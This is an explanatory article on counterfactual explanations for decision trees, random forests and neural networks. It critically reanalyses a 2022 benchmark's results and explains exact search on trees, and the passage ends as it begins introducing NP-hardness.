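# Decision trees, random forests and neural networks: does the type of model change how hard counterfactual explanations are to find?

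## What a counterfactual explanation is and three ways it can be hard to find

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different in a person's data for an automated system to reach a different decision about them. The usual example is a loan. Someone with an income of £30,000 a year applies to a bank, a statistical model scores the application, and the bank refuses. The counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have lent the money if the applicant's income had been £45,000.

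Both the example and the idea in its present form come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discusses whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that a model's inner workings are hard to explain, and that such an explanation may be of little use to the applicant. A counterfactual avoids the difficulty because it describes only how the decision depends on facts outside the model. They took the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy. Of all the altered applications that would have succeeded, the ideal one is the most similar to the real one. They acknowledged that several different counterfactuals may sometimes help a person more than the single closest one.

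This idea does not depend on the kind of model the bank uses, but the kind of model may still matter in practice. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) ask whether counterfactuals are more difficult to find or to interpret for a neural network than for a random forest or a decision tree. The answer depends a good deal on what "difficult to find" means.

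### The problem in symbols

The search for the smallest sufficient change is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, a list of values such as income, debts and age, which the field calls features. An altered version of that list is x′. The function f is the model, which assigns every input to a class such as "refuse" or "approve", and y′ is the class the applicant wants. The distance d measures how much x′ differs from x. Any x′ that meets the constraint is a valid counterfactual, and the one at the smallest distance is the closest counterfactual. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give the problem in this form, and it is still the standard definition in Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in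 XAI*. (Wachter and colleagues solved a variant that turns the constraint into a penalty for missing the desired output.)

The model affects the problem only through the constraint. If a bank replaces a tree with a network, the applicant and the distance measure stay the same, but the set of approved inputs changes. So if the type of model makes counterfactuals harder to find, the reason must be the shape of that set or the information about it available to a search.

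The choice of d can change which counterfactual the search returns. Two common choices are the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 distance, the straight-line distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and looked for the change that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With the squared L2 distance on the raw numbers, and race held to one of its two recorded values, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. With an L1 distance that divides each change by the feature's typical spread in the data, the search for the same student and network returned a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 32.4.

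### How the three models turn an input into a decision

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether income is at least £45,000. Each answer leads to another test or to an end point, called a leaf, which holds a decision. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) describes how a tree with L leaves divides the space of possible inputs into L boxes. Each box is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each feature, either of which may be infinite. All applicants in one box get the same decision, and a single tree rarely has more than several hundred boxes.

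A random forest is a collection of such trees. Each is trained on a random sample of the data, with random subsets of the features, and the forest decides by majority vote. (Boosted trees add up scores instead; both kinds of model are called tree ensembles.) An applicant falls in one leaf of every tree, so the vote is constant wherever the same leaves overlap, and each overlap is again a box. T trees with L leaves each can produce up to L^T overlaps. Many are empty, but when Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the nonempty ones for random forests on several small datasets, they found more than a million with only a handful of trees. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) instead count the cells of a grid formed by all the thresholds that the trees apply to each feature. A feature with h thresholds has h + 1 intervals, and the number of cells is the product of these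 interval counts over all features. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion cells.

A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds a constant. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, the unit then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of which units output zero, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The network therefore divides the input space into flat-sided pieces that do not overlap, which *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) calls convex polytopes, with a single formula for each piece. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) adds that every piece corresponds to one pattern. A network with 40 units has at most 2^40 patterns, about a trillion, though a great many never occur.

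Inside each box of a forest, the output is constant, so a small change to the applicant's income has no effect until it crosses a threshold, where the vote may jump. Inside each piece of a ReLU network, the output generally slopes, so a search that can measure the slope, or gradient, can use it to find the direction that leads toward approval, at least locally.

### Costly, distant or useless

A counterfactual can be hard to find because the search takes a lot of computation, because even the closest one is far from the applicant, or because the ones found are unrealistic or unintelligible. These difficulties have different causes and need not occur together, though people who worry about complex models often have all three in mind at once.

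Finding a counterfactual takes much more computation if the search must also prove that no closer one exists. Checking that a candidate is valid takes one run of the model, but proving that it is the closest means ruling out everything nearer. An exact search provides this proof, while a heuristic search returns a valid counterfactual without it. Artelt and colleagues note that most methods in use are heuristic and cannot guarantee the best answer.

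The distance to the closest counterfactual, by contrast, depends only on the model, the applicant and the distance measure, so changing the search algorithm or adding computing power cannot shorten it.

An invented example shows that the distance to a counterfactual and the computation needed to find it are separate difficulties. Suppose every feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and distance is measured with L1. One bank uses a decision tree with a single test, which approves anyone whose income is at least 0.9. The applicant's income is 0.3, so one subtraction shows that the closest counterfactual is 0.6 away, more than half the full range of incomes. Another bank uses a random forest with thirty features. Each feature has a threshold just 0.01 above the applicant's value, and all the other thresholds are much further away. Each combination of small increases leads to a different cell,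 so there are more than a billion cells close to the applicant. Suppose the vote changes to approval only when a particular fifteen features increase together. That counterfactual is 0.15 away, a quarter of the distance in the tree, but a search that tries the combinations one by one must rule out about 459 million smaller ones before establishing that this one is the closest. Good algorithms skip most of that work on most forests, but the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to do so on all of them.

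The forest's counterfactual is close to the original application, but it would also be poor advice. The applicant would have to change fifteen things slightly, instead of making the one large change in the tree's counterfactual, which anybody can understand.

Computing time and distance get mixed up in experiments, because a heuristic search can save time by returning a more distant counterfactual. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada search only those boxes of a forest that contain a real data point. Their method takes less than a second even on their largest forests of ordinary trees, but the counterfactuals it returns are in general further away than the closest ones. A distance found by a heuristic search is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the closest counterfactual. If such a search reports longer distances for one type of model than for another, the closest counterfactuals may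 really be further away, or the search may just work less well on that type of model.

### How researchers measure the result

Proximity is the distance between the counterfactual and the original input, usually L1 or L2. Sparsity is the number of features that change. *NICE* (2021) treats sparsity as a special case of proximity, since the number of changed features is also a distance (L0), but the two measures can conflict, as they do for the forest and the tree above. The usual argument for sparsity is that people find short explanations easier to follow. This assumption is reasonable, but for a long time few researchers tested it. None of the 39 papers on search algorithms that Verma and colleagues reviewed included a study with users.

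Plausibility is the degree to which a counterfactual resembles real data and respects fixed facts. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) gives the example of a credit applicant who is told he needs to earn a negative amount of money. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes stricter and looser versions of plausibility. The loosest requires only that each value be admissible for its feature. A stricter one requires the whole combination of values to lie where real data are dense, and another requires it to match, or nearly match, an actual or typical record. None of these guarantees that a person can act on the result. A student refused a visa may closely resemble successful applicants born in another country, but she cannot change her birthplace. Many authors therefore treat such fixed facts separately, under the name "actionability".

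*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that the distance between an input and its counterfactual should be used to judge plausibility only if the distance measure has some grounding in psychology, with evidence that it tracks what people find plausible.

Coverage is the share of inputs for which a method returns a counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues define it more strictly, counting only people for whom a plausible counterfactual exists. Coverage is easy to overlook and can distort a method's other measures. If a method fails on the difficult applicants, its average distance leaves them out and looks better than that of a method that found a counterfactual for everyone.

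These measures conflict even when the model stays the same. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 search methods on 18 datasets under one protocol. Among the methods that explain individual decisions, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, but these could fall in regions where real data are sparse. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which first learn the distribution of the data, produced more realistic counterfactuals, and DiCE changed the fewest features. Running times ranged from under one second to more than 470 seconds, and the slowest method, CEGP, did not find the closest counterfactuals. An earlier comparison, *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (Guidotti, 2022), also found no method that delivered every desirable property together. The results in *CEL* are averages over logistic regression (a simple linear model) and a basic neural network, so they show how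 much depends on the method but not how much depends on the model.

### Readable models and accessible models

The terms "white box" and "black box" have two uses in this literature, and confusing them leads to wrong expectations. Moreira and colleagues use them to describe how readable a model is. A decision tree is a white box because a person can follow its tests, a neural network is a black box because nobody can interpret its weights, and a random forest is a grey box. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses them to describe how much access a method has to the model. A black-box method can only submit inputs and receive outputs, while a white-box method has access to the model itself. Verma and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the complete internals, the gradients, or the predictions alone.

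A model's readability is independent of access to its internals. The network that Wachter and colleagues trained on the law students was tiny by modern standards, but it still had 941 weights, and they thought it would be challenging to convey the weights' joint effect to anyone. A search program with access to the file can use all 941 to compute any gradient it needs. A person could read a one-page decision tree in a minute if a bank published it. But if the bank keeps the tree on a server behind a web form, an outside adviser can only fill in the form and wait for a yes or a no, and has to guess the tree's thresholds from those answers.

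Outsiders are more likely to face a closed tree, whose structure they can't see, than an open one. Karimi and colleagues think an organisation that doesn't run the search in-house is unlikely to share its training data, its model's parameters or even unlimited use of its prediction service. It therefore helps to use "white box" and "black box" only for how readable a model is, and to state separately what access the search has. A tree may be easier to search because it divides the inputs into few regions, but only a method that can see those regions can exploit this. A method that works from predictions alone treats a tree, a forest and a network in the same way, so equal success on all three is not evidence that their structures are equally easy to search.

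## The benchmark that compared a tree, a forest and a neural network

Moreira and colleagues ran the same searches on all three types of model, using methods designed to work on any model. Their main claim became weaker over successive versions of the study. Chou, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) released the first preprint, *Benchmark Evaluation of Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, in March and wrote in its abstract that the type of model has no impact on the counterfactuals. The same people revised it that September, with Moreira's name first, and wrote "no significant impact" in one sentence and "little impact" in another. The final version, in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*, covers 25 datasets instead of five and uses "little impact" in its abstract. The detailed figures below all come from the September preprint, so they cover only the five datasets.

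Two of the five datasets contain only numbers. Breast Cancer has 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours, and Diabetes has 8 for each of 768 patients. The other three mix numbers with categories such as occupation. They are Adult (whether a person has a high income), COMPAS (whether a defendant reoffends) and German Credit (whether a borrower is a good risk). For each dataset, Chou and colleagues trained a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network on 80% of the records. They then drew 20 test inputs at random from the rest and ran each search method five times on each input. Two of the four methods cannot handle categories, so they ran only on the numerical datasets. This gave 42 combinations of dataset, model and method, with 100 runs for each.

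### How the four methods search

Growing Spheres needs only the model's predictions. It draws random points in a ball around the original input and checks their classes. If some of them already belong to the other class, the method shrinks the ball until none do. It then samples thin shells, each a little further out than the last, until a point of the other class turns up. Such a point usually differs from the original in every feature, so a clean-up step restores the original values one feature at a time, smallest changes first, for as long as the class stays the desired one. Chou and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

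‖x − x′‖₂ + γ‖x − x′‖₀

which is the straight-line distance plus a penalty γ for every changed feature.

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) returns several counterfactuals at once so that a person can choose among them. Its loss function penalizes missing the desired class and distance from the original, using L1 distance with each feature divided by its typical spread. It also rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. The user can name features, such as age, that must stay fixed. After the search, DiCE adjusts the numerical features again so that fewer of them differ from the original, as described in InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_tensorflow1*.

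DiCE can use gradient descent to minimise its loss only if the model has useful gradients, which trees and forests lack. For those models it offers other procedures, the simplest of which tries random values for a few features at a time. The benchmark's DiCE runs took between 0.01 and 0.20 seconds on average. This speed suggests that they used random sampling on all three models.

The prototype method pulls the search toward a typical member of the desired class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, introduced it as a faster search that would also give more realistic results. ALIBI, an open-source library from the company Seldon, contains an implementation, and Seldon's *CFProto*, the guide to it, gives the loss as

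c·L_pred + β·L₁ + L₂ + L_AE + L_proto

L_pred penalises a prediction that is still in the original class. L₁ and L₂ penalise distance from the original record. L_AE uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct records, and it grows when a candidate looks unlike the data as a whole. L_proto is the distance to the prototype, which is either an average of encoded records from the desired class or a real record found by nearest-neighbour search. The program repeatedly moves the candidate a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and keeps the nearest candidate that the model assigns to another class.

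Chou and colleagues ran ALIBI's version of the method from Wachter and colleagues, which the preprint spells "WatcherCF". The method balances the prediction against the distance and has no term for realism. The defaults in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.counterfactual* module differ from the usual statement of the problem in two ways. The distance is a plain L1, not divided by each feature's spread as in the preprint's formula. The target probability is 1.0 with a tolerance of 0.05, so a candidate counts only when the model gives the new class a probability of at least 95%. If the benchmark kept that setting, WatcherCF was searching for points well inside the other class, and its distances are a poor measure of how near the edge of that class is.

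### The distances that differ

The results for Growing Spheres and DiCE are below. Each cell gives the averages for the tree, the forest and the network, in that order. Both methods found a counterfactual on every run.

| Dataset and method | L1 distance | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer, Growing Spheres | 0.13 / 0.73 / 1.04 | 1.73 / 7.36 / 12.06 | 0.13 / 0.63 / 4.45 |
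| Diabetes, Growing Spheres | 0.04 / 0.19 / 0.31 | 1.25 / 3.56 / 5.17 | 0.15 / 0.47 / 2.17 |
| Breast Cancer, DiCE | 0.94 / 3.13 / 1.35 | 2.43 / 7.40 / 2.46 | 0.03 / 0.13 / 0.01 |
| Diabetes, DiCE | 0.63 / 0.79 / 0.73 | 1.53 / 1.86 / 1.66 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Adult, DiCE | 1.95 / 1.87 / 2.01 | 1.71 / 1.74 / 1.65 | 0.17 / 0.19 / 0.20 |
| COMPAS, DiCE | 1.19 / 1.16 / 1.45 | 1.37 / 1.52 / 1.60 | 0.06 / 0.09 / 0.10 |
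| German Credit, DiCE | 2.52 / 3.67 / 3.79 | 1.68 / 2.36 / 2.36 | 0.14 / 0.20 / 0.20 |

The Growing Spheres results are hard to reconcile with "no significant impact". On Breast Cancer, the network's counterfactuals are eight times as far from the original input as the tree's, change seven times as many features and take about 34 times as long to find. The forest falls between them on all three measures. The order is the same on Diabetes.

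The results for DiCE are more mixed. On Adult the three models hardly differ, so "little impact" would be a fair summary of that dataset alone. On Breast Cancer the forest's counterfactuals are more than twice as distant as the network's and change three times as many features. On German Credit the tree's counterfactuals are about a third closer than those of the other two models. The tree has the shortest distance on three of the five datasets, and the forest's distance is slightly shorter than the tree's on the other two.

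Chou and colleagues conclude that decision trees give the best counterfactuals, though a few pages later they report no significant impact. They reason that one can read a counterfactual off a tree by taking a different branch. A person or program with access to the tree can do that, but none of the four methods uses the branches. If the tree did better here, the cause must be where its boundaries lie or how the searches happened to behave on it.

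The clean-up step in Growing Spheres probably accounts for part of the gap. Suppose a random point lands in another leaf of a tree because one measurement crossed a threshold. The clean-up can undo the other 29 changes, which had no effect, and leave a short move in one feature. In a network, nearly every feature contributes a little to the output, so undoing a change often returns the candidate to its original class, and more of the changes have to stay. The figures for Breast Cancer fit this account. Many small changes increase the L2 distance less than the L1 distance, and the L2 distance is 0.11 for the tree, 0.29 for the forest and 0.33 for the network. By that measure, the network's counterfactuals are three times as far away as the tree's and only slightly further than the forest's.

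Growing Spheres is also a heuristic search, so its distances are only upper limits on the distance to the closest counterfactual. For a network, that counterfactual might be much nearer than 1.04, in a direction that random points in 30 dimensions rarely hit.

"Little impact" can be read charitably as a claim that the model matters less than the search method. On the Breast Cancer tree, the average distance runs from 0.13 with Growing Spheres to 24.84 with WatcherCF, a factor of about 190. A factor of eight between models looks modest by comparison. For these datasets, someone would gain more from picking the right search method than from worrying about the model, but that doesn't make the model's effect negligible.

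A short distance did not guarantee a sensible explanation, either. Chou and colleagues traced one Diabetes patient through the decision tree. Growing Spheres followed her path to depth 7, then left it by raising her age from 34 to 39, which implies that she could avoid diabetes by getting five years older. DiCE, with age and pregnancies held fixed, left the path at depth 5 by reducing her skin thickness from 33 to 9.9. This change is larger, but skin thickness has some connection with insulin resistance. Chou and colleagues inspected paths only in the tree, so this part of their study does not compare types of model.

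### The distances that do not differ

The other two methods produced a very different set of numbers, again in the order tree, forest, network.

| Dataset and method | L1 distance | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer, prototype | 9.83 / 9.83 / 9.83 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 24.72 / 254.70 / 81.60 |
| Breast Cancer, WatcherCF | 24.84 / 24.84 / 24.84 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 2.05 / 63.71 / 16.76 |
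| Diabetes, prototype | 2.51 / 2.49 / 2.60 | 0.60 / 0.45 / 0.45 | 22.28 / 250.11 / 71.34 |
| Diabetes, WatcherCF | 5.17 / 5.09 / 5.79 | 0.60 / 0.45 / 0.55 | 1.84 / 54.71 / 14.07 |
| Adult, prototype | 12.88 / 12.88 / 12.86 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 29.08 / 264.75 / 82.46 |
| COMPAS, prototype | 7.07 / 7.51 / 5.48 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 32.10 / 290.92 / 76.20 |
| German Credit, prototype | 21.32 / 23.20 / 22.95 | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.50 | 30.39 / 249.68 / 84.73 |

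On the Breast Cancer dataset, both methods have the same average distance for all three models, to two decimal places. The L2 distance, the number of changed features and the coverage are also identical. This is a warning sign, because a tree, a forest and a network do not have exactly the same decision boundaries. Even if the type of model made no difference to how hard counterfactuals are to find, the results would probably be only similar.

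The coverage column shows that these averages come from very few test inputs. With 20 test inputs, a coverage of 0.25 means five inputs if all five runs on an input succeed or fail together. The averages in the table support this reading. On Breast Cancer, the prototype method changed 29.60 features on average, which is 148 divided by 5. On COMPAS, its averages of 6.50, 7.00 and 6.00 are 26 divided by 4, 28 divided by 4 and 12 divided by 2. The network's seemingly shorter distance on COMPAS, 5.48, therefore appears to be based on two defendants, which is too few to tell whether networks have closer counterfactuals than trees.

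WatcherCF's distances are also odd. For every input it solved, it changed all 30 Breast Cancer features by an average of 0.83 each, for a total (L1) distance of 24.84. For a given L1 distance, the L2 distance is smallest when every feature changes by the same amount. Here that minimum would be 24.84 divided by the square root of 30, or 4.54, and the reported L2 distance is 4.58. The method must have changed all the features by nearly equal amounts, which is strange for a search that is supposed to respond to a model in which some features matter more than others.

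For the Diabetes patient, WatcherCF proposed raising her age from 34 to 81, her body mass index from 34 to 67 and her number of pregnancies from 7 to 17. Each new value is the highest in the dataset for that feature. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the method taking the first branch of the tree that leads to the other class, but the ALIBI program receives only predictions and has no access to the branches. A simpler explanation, though only an inference, is that the search raised every feature to the top of its allowed range and stopped there.

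This would account for the identical distances. A tumour's distance from the corner depends only on the tumour, while the model determines whether the corner counts as a counterfactual. That result could easily be the same for three accurate models on the same 15 tumours. On Diabetes it seems to have differed between models for some patients, since the coverage differs, and the average distances differ slightly too.

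### Why small steps reveal no slope on a tree

Both ALIBI methods rely on gradients, so it matters how the library obtains them. For a network in the TensorFlow format it can compute them exactly (true gradient search is a subject of its own). For any other model it has only a function that returns predictions, and it estimates the slope by changing each feature slightly up and slightly down and comparing the two predictions:

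slope ≈ [p(x + ε) − p(x − ε)] / 2ε

Here p is the predicted probability of a class and ε is the size of the step. The estimate works well on a smooth model. On a tree, p is constant inside each box, so the two predictions are equal and the estimate is zero unless a threshold lies between x − ε and x + ε. The tree's exact slope is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it does not exist.

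Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto* shows that the prototype method has no special routine for trees. The default step is 0.001, so the two points at which it tests the model are 0.002 apart. If a tree has three thresholds on a feature that runs from 0 to 1, the test points fall on either side of a threshold at about 0.6% of positions. Everywhere else, the model contributes nothing to the direction of the search.

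On a single tree, the estimated gradient gives no direction unless the step crosses a threshold, and then it is very large. If the probability jumps by 0.5, the estimated slope is 0.5 divided by 0.002, or 250. The program multiplies this by the weight c, which starts at 10, and caps the result at 1,000. With the initial learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of 1,000 moves the feature by 10 units, ten times its whole range, and the program then moves it back to the edge of the range the user allows.

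A forest suits the method a little better because it has many more thresholds, and each one shifts the average vote by a small amount. With 100 thresholds spread evenly over a feature, a step of 0.001 crosses one at about a fifth of positions. WatcherCF's default step of 0.01 is ten times larger and would cross one or two at any position. The estimates can then give a rough slope, since they average over several small jumps. How well the method works on a forest therefore depends on the step size and the number of trees as much as on the general properties of forests.

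When the estimate is zero, the other terms of the loss still have gradients. In the prototype method, these move the candidate toward the prototype and back toward the original, regardless of the model's current prediction. If the tree and the forest supply the same prototype, the search would follow almost the same path for both, and each model would only accept or reject points along it. If two models accept the same point, the distances are exactly equal.

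This plausibly explains why the figures for the tree and the forest match, but a neural network does have slopes, so its identical 9.83 needs another cause. Perhaps the network was so confident that its probabilities barely moved, or the prototype term outweighed everything else. Zero gradients also don't explain how WatcherCF failed. Without a slope or a prototype, only the distance penalty would affect the search, and it would keep the search at its starting point, but the search ended up in a far corner.

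Another possible cause is a known problem in the software. Seldon warns that the settings of a prototype search stay fixed within a session, even if the user creates a new search, so explaining several models in a row requires resetting TensorFlow by hand. If the benchmark ran through its three models without a reset, settings from one could have carried over to the next. That can't be the whole explanation, because the running times differ tenfold, so the program was evidently calling three different models. A mistake in compiling the results would also produce identical rows. The published figures don't show which of these happened, so the matching distances are not good evidence that the type of model is unimportant.

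### What the slow forest timings measure

The prototype method took about 255 seconds on the Breast Cancer forest, 25 on the tree and 82 on the network. Chou and colleagues suspect that the method was slow on the forest because of its autoencoder, rather than because forests are hard to search. They write that the method trains an autoencoder for every counterfactual and that it performs worse on tree-like models.

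In the ALIBI code, however, the autoencoder is optional, and the user trains it before passing it to the program. Even if the benchmark's scripts trained a new one each time, this would take about the same amount of computation for all three models, because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct the data regardless of which classifier it is used with.

The time taken by prediction calls is a more likely cause. By default, the program runs 10 rounds of 1,000 steps. When it has access only to a model's predictions, each step makes up to five calls: two for each of the two gradient estimates and one to check the new candidate's class. One explanation can therefore take up to about 50,000 calls. The program completes every step even if it finds a good counterfactual at the start.

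The running time is therefore roughly the time per model call multiplied by a nearly fixed number of calls. If the benchmark kept the defaults, the forest's 255 seconds works out to about 5 milliseconds per call, compared with half a millisecond for the tree. Those speeds are plausible for a forest and a single tree in ordinary software. The forest also took between 250 and 291 seconds on all five datasets, although they range from 8 to 30 features and coverage ranges from 0.20 to 0.45. If the search took longer on harder inputs, these times would probably vary more.

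So the tenfold slowdown matters to anyone waiting for a result, but it mostly reflects the time a forest takes to make any prediction. The same forest with a tenth of the trees would probably have been much faster, without the geometry becoming any easier for an exact search.

Van Looveren and Klaise designed their method to avoid this bottleneck. Seldon explains that one estimate of the slope takes 1,568 predictions for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The method can drop the L_pred term, so that only the prototype guides the search and the model makes one prediction after each step. In one example, this made the search about 100 times faster. The benchmark's long running times suggest that it kept the term, which would have helped the search little on a tree or a forest.

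The ranking changes for Growing Spheres, with the network slowest at 4.45 seconds on Breast Cancer, against 0.63 for the forest. This method does stop once it finds a counterfactual. On the network, it had to search further from the original input and then test more features one by one in the clean-up. Its running time may partly reflect a harder search, although the overhead of repeatedly calling the network on small batches could also explain much of it.

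### Accuracy and the missing test

Model types can be compared fairly only if the models are otherwise alike, and Chou and colleagues tried to train theirs to similar performance. They succeeded on Breast Cancer, where accuracy was 96% for the tree, 99% for the forest and 97% for the network. On Adult, the accuracies were 82%, 85% and 85%, in the same order. The match was looser on COMPAS (73%, 78%, 81%) and on Diabetes (79%, 79%, 73%), where the network was the least accurate.

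German Credit is the worst case, with accuracies of 68% for the tree, 79% for the forest and 77% for the neural network. Of its 1,000 borrowers, 700 are good risks, so a bank that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time, slightly more often than the tree. This is also the mixed dataset on which DiCE found clearly closer counterfactuals for the tree. A poor model may well have boundaries in odd places near many borrowers, in which case the short distances would reflect its errors. But poor accuracy cannot explain the Growing Spheres result on Breast Cancer, where the models are similarly accurate and the gap in distance is largest.

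Models with similar accuracy can also differ in size. The benchmark has one tree, one forest and one network per dataset, and the Diabetes tree was deep enough for a path to branch at level 7. A shallower tree might have had fewer, wider boxes with longer distances between them. The study does not vary the depth of the trees, the number of trees in the forest or the width of the network, so it cannot separate the effect of model type from the effect of size.

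Chou and colleagues report no statistical test to support their conclusion of "no significant impact". They base it on a chart of the distances by model, and their tables give averages without any measure of spread. The 100 runs come from 20 inputs, so they are not 100 independent observations. Repeating a search shows how much its result varies by chance, but it adds no new patients or borrowers.

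A suitable test would find each tumour's counterfactual under both the tree and the network, then examine the differences across all the tumours. Without the individual results, no one can say how often a gap like the one between 0.13 and 1.04 would arise by chance. Chance is a poor explanation, however, because the models rank in the same order on both numerical datasets and in every distance measure, except for one tie between the forest and the network. Still, two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule about trees and networks.

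### Whether faithfulness makes the model irrelevant

Chou and colleagues also argue that the type of model should have little effect on counterfactuals. Methods such as LIME explain a decision by fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one near the input in question. If the simple model fits badly, the explanation misdescribes the complicated one. The search for a counterfactual works on the model itself, so they argue that the result is always faithful to the model, whatever the model's type.

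The premise is sound for any counterfactual that the program has checked. If the bank's model approves the altered application, then the statement "you would have been approved with these values" is true of that model, whatever is inside it. But the conclusion does not follow, because equally faithful counterfactuals can be at different distances from the applicant. If an applicant scores 0.3 on the only feature that counts, a tree that approves scores of 0.4 or higher gives a counterfactual 0.1 away, while a network that approves scores of 0.9 or higher gives one 0.6 away. Faithfulness also does not show how hard the search was, since it concerns only the finished counterfactual.

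If anything, an explanation that follows the model closely should change when the model changes, unless the two models happen to agree around that input. Growing Spheres and the prototype method were both run on the same three Breast Cancer models. The average distances from Growing Spheres differed by a factor of eight, while the prototype method's average was 9.83 for all three models. The prototype method's result best fits the claim that the type of model has little impact, but it is also the result that looks insensitive to the model.

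## Why one decision tree is easy and larger models are hard in the worst case

The benchmark's four methods did not use the decision tree's branches. A program with access to the whole tree can use them to find the closest counterfactual and prove that no closer one exists, usually in a fraction of a second. For large forests and neural networks, nobody has an exact method that is fast in every case, and there are strong mathematical reasons to believe that no such method exists.

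### Checking every leaf

Suppose a bank uses a decision tree with two tests. The tree approves anyone with an income above £40,000, and then anyone else with debts of at most £8,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £16,000 fails both tests, so the bank refuses the loan.

Two of the tree's three leaves lead to approval. One contains everyone with an income above 40, whatever their debts. To reach it, the applicant's income has to rise from 30 to just over 40 while their debts stay at 16, which is an L1 distance of just over 10. The other approving leaf contains people with incomes of up to 40 and debts of up to 8. To reach it, the applicant's debts have to fall from 16 to 8 while their income stays at 30, which is a distance of 8. The closest counterfactual is therefore to cut the debts to 8.

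Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, give this algorithm for trees of any size. The program takes each leaf of the desired class and moves the input to the nearest point of the leaf's box, one feature at a time. If a feature has the value x and the box allows values from l to u, the nearest allowed value is

x′ = median(x, l, u)

If an approving leaf limits a feature to values between l and u, the allowed value closest to the applicant's value x is l if x is too low, u if x is too high, and x itself if it is already within the limits. The program adds up the sizes of the changes for each approving leaf and keeps the point with the smallest total. Every approved application belongs to exactly one approving leaf, so this point is the closest counterfactual overall.

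With L leaves and D features, the search computes at most L × D medians. For a tree with 500 leaves and 30 features, that is at most 15,000, which is very little work for a computer. Holding a feature fixed doesn't make the search harder. If the applicant's age must stay at 34, the program narrows each box to that age and skips any box that excludes it. For a category such as occupation, it tries each permitted value. It can also list the best point from every approving leaf, so the applicant above could see that an income above 40 would work too.

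Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also state that the answer is the same for the L1 distance, the squared L2 distance or any mixture of the two. This is true of the nearest point within one leaf, but the choice between leaves can differ. Suppose reaching one leaf requires changing one feature by 5, and reaching another requires changing two features by 3 each. The first leaf is closer by L1 (5 against 6), but the second is closer by squared L2 (18 against 25). The program therefore has to compare the leaves again for each distance, which takes very little computation.

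### Trees that test weighted sums

An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, for example whether income minus twice the debts is at least 5. Its leaves are flat-sided regions instead of boxes, so the program can no longer treat each feature separately. The applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 16 scores −2 and needs 7 more points. The smallest change by L1 is to cut debts by 3.5, while the smallest by L2 is to raise income by 1.4 and cut debts by 2.8.

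Finding the nearest point in such a region is a linear program for the L1 distance and a quadratic program for the L2 distance. Standard software solves both efficiently, and the search requires solving one program for each leaf of the desired class. Oblique trees also tend to have far fewer leaves than ordinary ones.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada timed their method on 20 test inputs per class from each of six datasets. With oblique trees and the L2 distance, the average search took 4 milliseconds on breast cancer data and 40 milliseconds on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 features. Adult was the slowest dataset, at about 700 milliseconds. Its categories become almost 100 yes-or-no variables, which make each leaf's problem a mixed-integer program. With ordinary trees, the averages ranged from under a millisecond on the breast cancer data to 130 milliseconds on Adult.

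They also tested Feature Tweaking, an earlier method that its inventors had described as optimal for a single tree. On the ordinary breast cancer tree, its counterfactuals had an average L2 distance of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the exact search. On Adult, it found a valid counterfactual for only 28% of inputs. So even on a single tree, a heuristic search can return counterfactuals that are, on average, almost three times as far away as the nearest ones.

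In principle, the leaf-checking method also works on a forest or a network. The median formula finds the nearest point in each cell of a forest, and a linear program does the same for each piece of a ReLU network. But the number of cells or pieces can grow exponentially with the number of trees or units. This alone does not make the problem hard, because a better method might skip most of them. Complexity theory addresses whether any method could skip enough of them to be fast in every case.

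### P, NP and NP-hardness

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. They call this polynomial time. The alternative is often exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. For an input of size 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the exponential algorithm would run for about 40 trillion years.

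P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm always answers correctly in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer.

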